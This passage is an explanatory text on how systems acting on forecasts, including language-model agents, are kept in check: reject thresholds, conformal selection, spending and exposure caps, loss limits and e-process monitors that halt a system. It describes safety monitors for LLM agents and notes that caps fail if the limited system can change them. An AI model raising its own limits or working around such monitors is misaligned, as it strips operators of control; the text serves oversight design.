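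The formula applies to the true chance of success, so the operator should correct the forecast before comparing it with the threshold. In the running example, acting in all 250 cycles at a cost of 1.5 each lost 103. If the loop can skip cycles for free and acts only when its winning estimate exceeds 1.5, it acts in about 197 cycles and still loses about 53. If it halves the estimate first, it acts in about 39 cycles and earns about 10.

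The threshold for acting rises when the system can hand the decision to a person. Suppose a right decision gains 1 and a wrong one loses 3. A person who is right 90% of the time then gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average. If using their time subtracts 0.2, handing over the case is worth 0.4, and the system should act alone only when its chance of being right is above 85%. An overconfident system will hand over too few cases, and will keep some of those where a person would help most.

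### Chow's reject rule

Early pattern-recognition systems had the same problem with characters they could not read reliably. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), by C. K. Chow, describes the best rule, which is to reject a character when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), by Franc, Prusa and Voracek, gives the general form, in which the system abstains if the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining.

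Franc and colleagues prove that two other goals lead to a rule of the same form: handling as many cases as possible while keeping the average loss on them below a target, and minimizing that loss while handling at least a given share of cases. But the goals can require very different thresholds. Suppose the system knows each case's true chance of success, these chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the gain and loss are again 1 and 3.

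| Goal | Acts above | Share of cases acted on | Success rate on those | Average gain per case offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average gain | 75% | 50% | 87.5% | 0.25 |
| Handle at least 80% of cases | 60% | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Error rate of at most 25% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 0 |

The last row shows the easy mistake of allowing an average error rate of 25%. That rate is the break-even point for a single action, so when the average reaches it, losses from the bad cases cancel the gains from the good ones and the operator makes no net gain. The middle row suits an operator whose staff can review only a fifth of the cases.

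Chow's rule guarantees that every case acted on is worth taking, provided that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds make sense if, for example, forecasts made with 80% confidence are right 70% of the time for one type of option and 90% of the time for another. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also describes Chow's rule as inappropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, as nearly every system that acts on its own forecasts does.

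### Whether language models apply a threshold themselves

An operator could state the gain and loss in the prompt and leave the decision to the model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes tests that do roughly this. The instructions name a confidence level t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, so that answering pays only above t. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

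In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried penalties from 0.1 to 100 on ten models released in 2025. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made hardly any difference. The researchers then applied the threshold outside the model, using its stated confidence. The table shows some results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled by the size of the penalty.

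| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with the outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The outside rule raised all ten models' scores and removed much of the loss, but every score remained below zero, the score for never answering. The right formula could not make up for overconfident forecasts, because the threshold at these penalties is at least 91% and the models often stated higher confidence than that when they were wrong.

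Other evidence suggests that models make some use of their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B abstained more often when its confidence was low, and also when the instructions set a higher threshold. Without a stated threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 38.6%. That is the right level only if the harm from a wrong answer is about 0.63 times the benefit of a right one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training models to follow such thresholds directly, and reports that an earlier attempt failed to produce different behavior at different thresholds. Until such training is shown to work reliably, it is safer to compare a corrected probability with the threshold in ordinary code.

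### Conformal selection

Conformal selection limits the share of bad choices without assuming that the forecasts are calibrated. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) developed it for screening tasks, such as choosing which molecules to test as drugs. It needs past cases with known results that the forecasting model did not train on.

For success or failure, a simple version has three steps:

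1. For each new option, count the past failures that had a higher forecast. Add one and divide by the number of past cases plus one. This is the option's p-value.
2. Choose a limit q for the share of bad selections, such as 10%.
3. With m new options, find the largest number k for which at least k options have a p-value of at most q × k/m, and select those.

Suppose there are 999 past cases and 100 new options, and the method selects 20 of the new options. Each selected option has a p-value of at most 0.1 × 20/100 = 0.02, so at most 19 past failures had a higher forecast. If about 2% of past cases failed despite forecasts above that level, about 2 of the 100 new options should too, which is 10% of the 20 selected.

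Jin and Candès prove that the expected share of bad selections is at most q for any forecasting model, as long as the new options come from the same distribution as the past cases. If the model is poor, the method will select very few options.

The overall error rate of prediction sets may not hold for the cases a system selects. Jin and Candès showed this with molecules tested against HIV, of which only 3% were active. For each molecule, they computed a set of possible results that contained the true one 90% of the time overall, then selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. When the sets contained the true result 99% of the time, more than 35% of the selected molecules were still inactive, because the sets were right at that rate on average over all molecules, not over the selected ones.

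Conformal selection guarantees less than it may seem to when a loop considers one option at a time, because it limits the share of all cycles in which the system acts and fails, not the share of its actions that fail. With that limit set at q = 10%, a system that acts in 12% of cycles could fail in 10% of cycles, so 83% of its actions could be failures. With longer lists, cycles in which the method selects nothing also count as error-free. If a loop takes only the top option from the selected set, the limit for the set doesn't apply to that option. The method also counts all failures equally, so it suits actions whose failures are similarly serious.

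The original method may drop an earlier selection when new options arrive, but a loop can't undo an action it has already taken. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) makes each selection final and lets the system reconsider rejected options later. *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data* (2026) also covers options that the system can consider only once, on arrival.

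Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, manage such a stream with an error budget. With a limit of 10%, the budget starts at no more than 0.1. Judging an option subtracts the p-value threshold used for it, and each selection after the first adds 0.1. When a result shows that an option was good, the method restores the amount subtracted for it. If the system learns results only for the options it takes, only those can restore budget, and late results restore it late. The method limits the expected number of bad actions relative to the expected number of actions, which over a long run is much closer to what a loop's operator wants to know.

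### What caps do

Unlike thresholds and selection methods, caps don't depend on forecasts or on past data that resemble the future. If no action can lose more than its stake, a cap of $10 per action and 20 actions per day limits the daily loss to $200, even if every forecast is wrong.

A cap on total exposure limits how much the system can have at risk at one time. With an exposure cap of $100, the system above can hold at most ten open positions. But when those settle it can open ten more, so it can still lose $200 in a day, or $50,000 over 250 days. To limit the loss over the whole run, an operator needs a separate cap on cumulative losses.

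Caps limit losses without improving the forecasts. If the system that loses 0.2 per action cuts its stakes to a tenth, it loses 0.02 per action and is wrong just as often. A profitable system with the same cap earns a tenth of what it could. Caps are therefore most valuable when the operator knows little about how reliable the forecasts are, and the operator can relax them as results accumulate.

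The arithmetic also fails if an action can do more harm than its recorded stake covers. For example, a program may spend only a few cents on an operation that deletes a customer's files. A cap gives little protection if the system it limits can change the cap.

US law already requires caps on automated trading, among other orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5 for brokers who trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US securities markets.) Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

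- orders that would exceed credit or capital limits set in advance, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole
- orders whose price or size is outside appropriate limits, judged one at a time or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's trading program can't raise its own limits. The broker may use a written contract to leave certain regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify it annually.

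The rule specifies no dollar amounts and does not require that trades be likely to make money. A broker can comply fully while its customers' programs steadily lose money within their limits.

### Fixed horizons and loss limits

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed horizon, such as a review after 100 actions. This rule doesn't bias the record, because the results don't affect when the record ends. But a system that loses 0.2 per action will lose 20 on average before anyone intervenes.

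A loss limit responds to results, but it can't make an unfavorable bet favorable. Suppose every action loses 0.2 on average, whatever happened before it. A stopping rule that uses only past results decides whether the next action takes place, but can't change what that action is worth. The average total is therefore

−0.2 × average number of actions

for any such rule that is certain to stop within some fixed number of actions. For the system that is right 70% of the time, a loss limit of 15 stops it after about 79 actions on average, with an average loss of nearly 16. (The loss slightly exceeds the limit because each failure costs 3.) Stopping sooner reduces the loss only because the system acts less.

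The same limit sometimes halts a good system. A system that is right 80% of the time gains 0.2 per action on average, but it has about an 11% chance of ever falling 15 below its starting point.

Stopping after good results inflates the recorded success rate but doesn't create a profit. Suppose someone makes even bets with a 50% chance of winning, and stops as soon as they are ahead or after three bets. They finish ahead in 62.5% of runs, and the average success rate per run is 67%. The average profit is zero because losing runs are longer and, on average, lose more than winning runs gain. Grok 4.20's losing run in *Prediction Arena* would also have looked like a success if the record had ended on February 6.

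### A monitor for overconfidence

A stopping rule can also test the forecasts directly. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If she notices a strong bias after six months and tests for it then, an ordinary significance test is invalid because the data influenced when she ran it. If she waits the full year, the bias may change direction and cancel out. They propose using an e-process, the kind of running score that PACE uses to accept changes. She can check it every day without making the test invalid.

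For a system that states 80% each time, start a score at 1. Multiply it by 0.8 after each success and by 1.8 after each failure, and halt the system if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 80%, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1

and if the true rate is higher, the average is below 1. As with PACE, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the system runs. The actual chance at a true rate of 80% is about 4%, because the last failure usually takes the score past 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains why the chance is lower still over a limited number of actions.

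If the true rate is 60%, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of

0.6 × log(0.8) + 0.4 × log(1.8) = 0.101

per action. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so the monitor halts the system after about 30 actions, or slightly more because of the overshoot.

The same method works when the stated probability p changes from one action to the next. A success multiplies the score by p, and a failure multiplies it by 1 + p. The average multiplier is again 1 when p is right, because p × p + (1 − p) × (1 + p) = 1.

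Small errors take much longer to detect. The table compares the monitor above with a gentler one that multiplies the score by 0.95 after a success and 1.2 after a failure. Both halt when the score reaches 20.

| True success rate | Multipliers 0.8 and 1.8 | Multipliers 0.95 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | halts after about 32 actions | halts after about 73 actions |
| 70% | halts after about 160 actions | halts after about 160 actions |
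| 75% | halts in only about 36% of runs | halts after about 430 actions |
| 80% or more | halts in at most 5% of runs | halts in at most 5% of runs |

At a true rate of 70%, the system loses about 32 before either monitor halts it, twice as much as under the loss limit of 15. This comparison is slightly unfair because the loss limit also halts a system that is sound more than twice as often as the monitors do. When the gain and loss are fixed, a loss limit is a monitor of the same kind. A score that is multiplied by 0.869 after each success and by 1.525 after each failure also has an average of 1 at a true rate of 80%, and it depends only on how far the system is ahead or behind.

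The two rules behave differently when payoffs vary. Suppose a program buys contracts at ten cents and gives each a 12% chance of paying. Twenty losses in a row would lose all the money staked and could easily trigger a loss limit, but they would raise the monitor's score only to 9.6, because the program's forecasts already implied that most of these bets would lose. An operator may well want both rules, since a well-calibrated program can still run out of money.

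Similar monitors can stop a language-model agent partway through a task. In *E-valuator* (2025), another model scores the agent's work after each step, and a test compares the scores so far with those typical of successful and failed runs. The operator limits how often the test wrongly flags a successful run. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a less strict threshold can catch more failures, but the limit then doesn't hold for every set of past runs used to set the threshold.

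### Delayed results

Late results weaken a monitor because the system keeps acting while it waits. If it acts once a day and results take 30 days, it takes about 30 more actions after the one whose result should have halted it. At a true loss rate of 60%, 18 of these lose on average. A cap on the number of unresolved actions limits these losses.

Late results can also invalidate the 5% limit. Suppose the system places three bets on the same event before learning any of the results. If the event has an 80% chance of going well, the score is multiplied by 0.8³ = 0.51 when it does and by 1.8³ = 5.83 when it doesn't. The average multiplier is 1.58, so the score would rise on average even if the forecasts were correct.

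If results always arrive within three cycles, the operator can keep three scores, each covering every third action, so that the result of each action is known before the next one in the same score. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) combines such scores by averaging them. More simply, the operator can halt when any score reaches 60. This preserves the 5% limit because each score then has at most a 1.67% chance of causing a false halt, but it makes detection slower.

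### Restarts and false alarms

A long record of success can also delay a halt. After 100 actions at a true success rate of 80%, the score is typically about 0.002. If the rate then falls to 60%, the score takes about 60 actions to return to 1 and another 30 to reach 20. Resetting the score every month would shorten this delay, but each reset adds another chance of a false alarm. Over twelve months, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 46%.

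*E-detectors* (2022) offers a more systematic solution, in which the operator starts a new score at every action and adds up all the scores. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes this version and one that resets a single score. In a simple version of the reset, if the score is below 1, the operator raises it to 1 before the next multiplication.

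Both rules will eventually halt even a sound system, but they guarantee a minimum average time before that happens. After t actions by a sound system, the sum contains t scores that each average at most 1, so it averages at most t. A sound system therefore runs for at least 1,000 actions on average if the operator halts it when the sum reaches 1,000. The reset version is never higher than the sum, so it has the same guarantee. If the true rate falls to 60%, the reset version halts the system within about 70 actions on average, however good the earlier record was. A different design can limit the chance of ever halting a sound system, but it typically takes longer to detect later changes.

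How strict the monitor should be depends on how much is lost during a halt. Suppose a person takes as long to review the system as the system takes to perform 50 actions. A sound system then misses 10 in gains during a false halt. The chance of a false halt is at most 5%, so the expected loss is at most 0.5. A system with a true rate of 60% loses about 19 before the monitor halts it, compared with 600 over 1,000 actions without a monitor.

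False halts matter more if nobody is available to restart the system. A sound system that halts permanently with 10,000 actions still to come would forgo gains of 2,000. Raising the threshold from 20 to 100 cuts the chance of a false halt to at most 1%, but it delays a justified halt from about 32 actions to about 48, which adds about 10 to the losses.

Whoever reviews a halted system should look for the type of option that caused the failures, because one badly forecast type can halt an otherwise sound system. The reviewer also needs the authority to keep the system switched off. Restarts also need a cap, because if the system is restarted unchanged and its true rate is still 60%, it will lose another 19 or so before each new halt.
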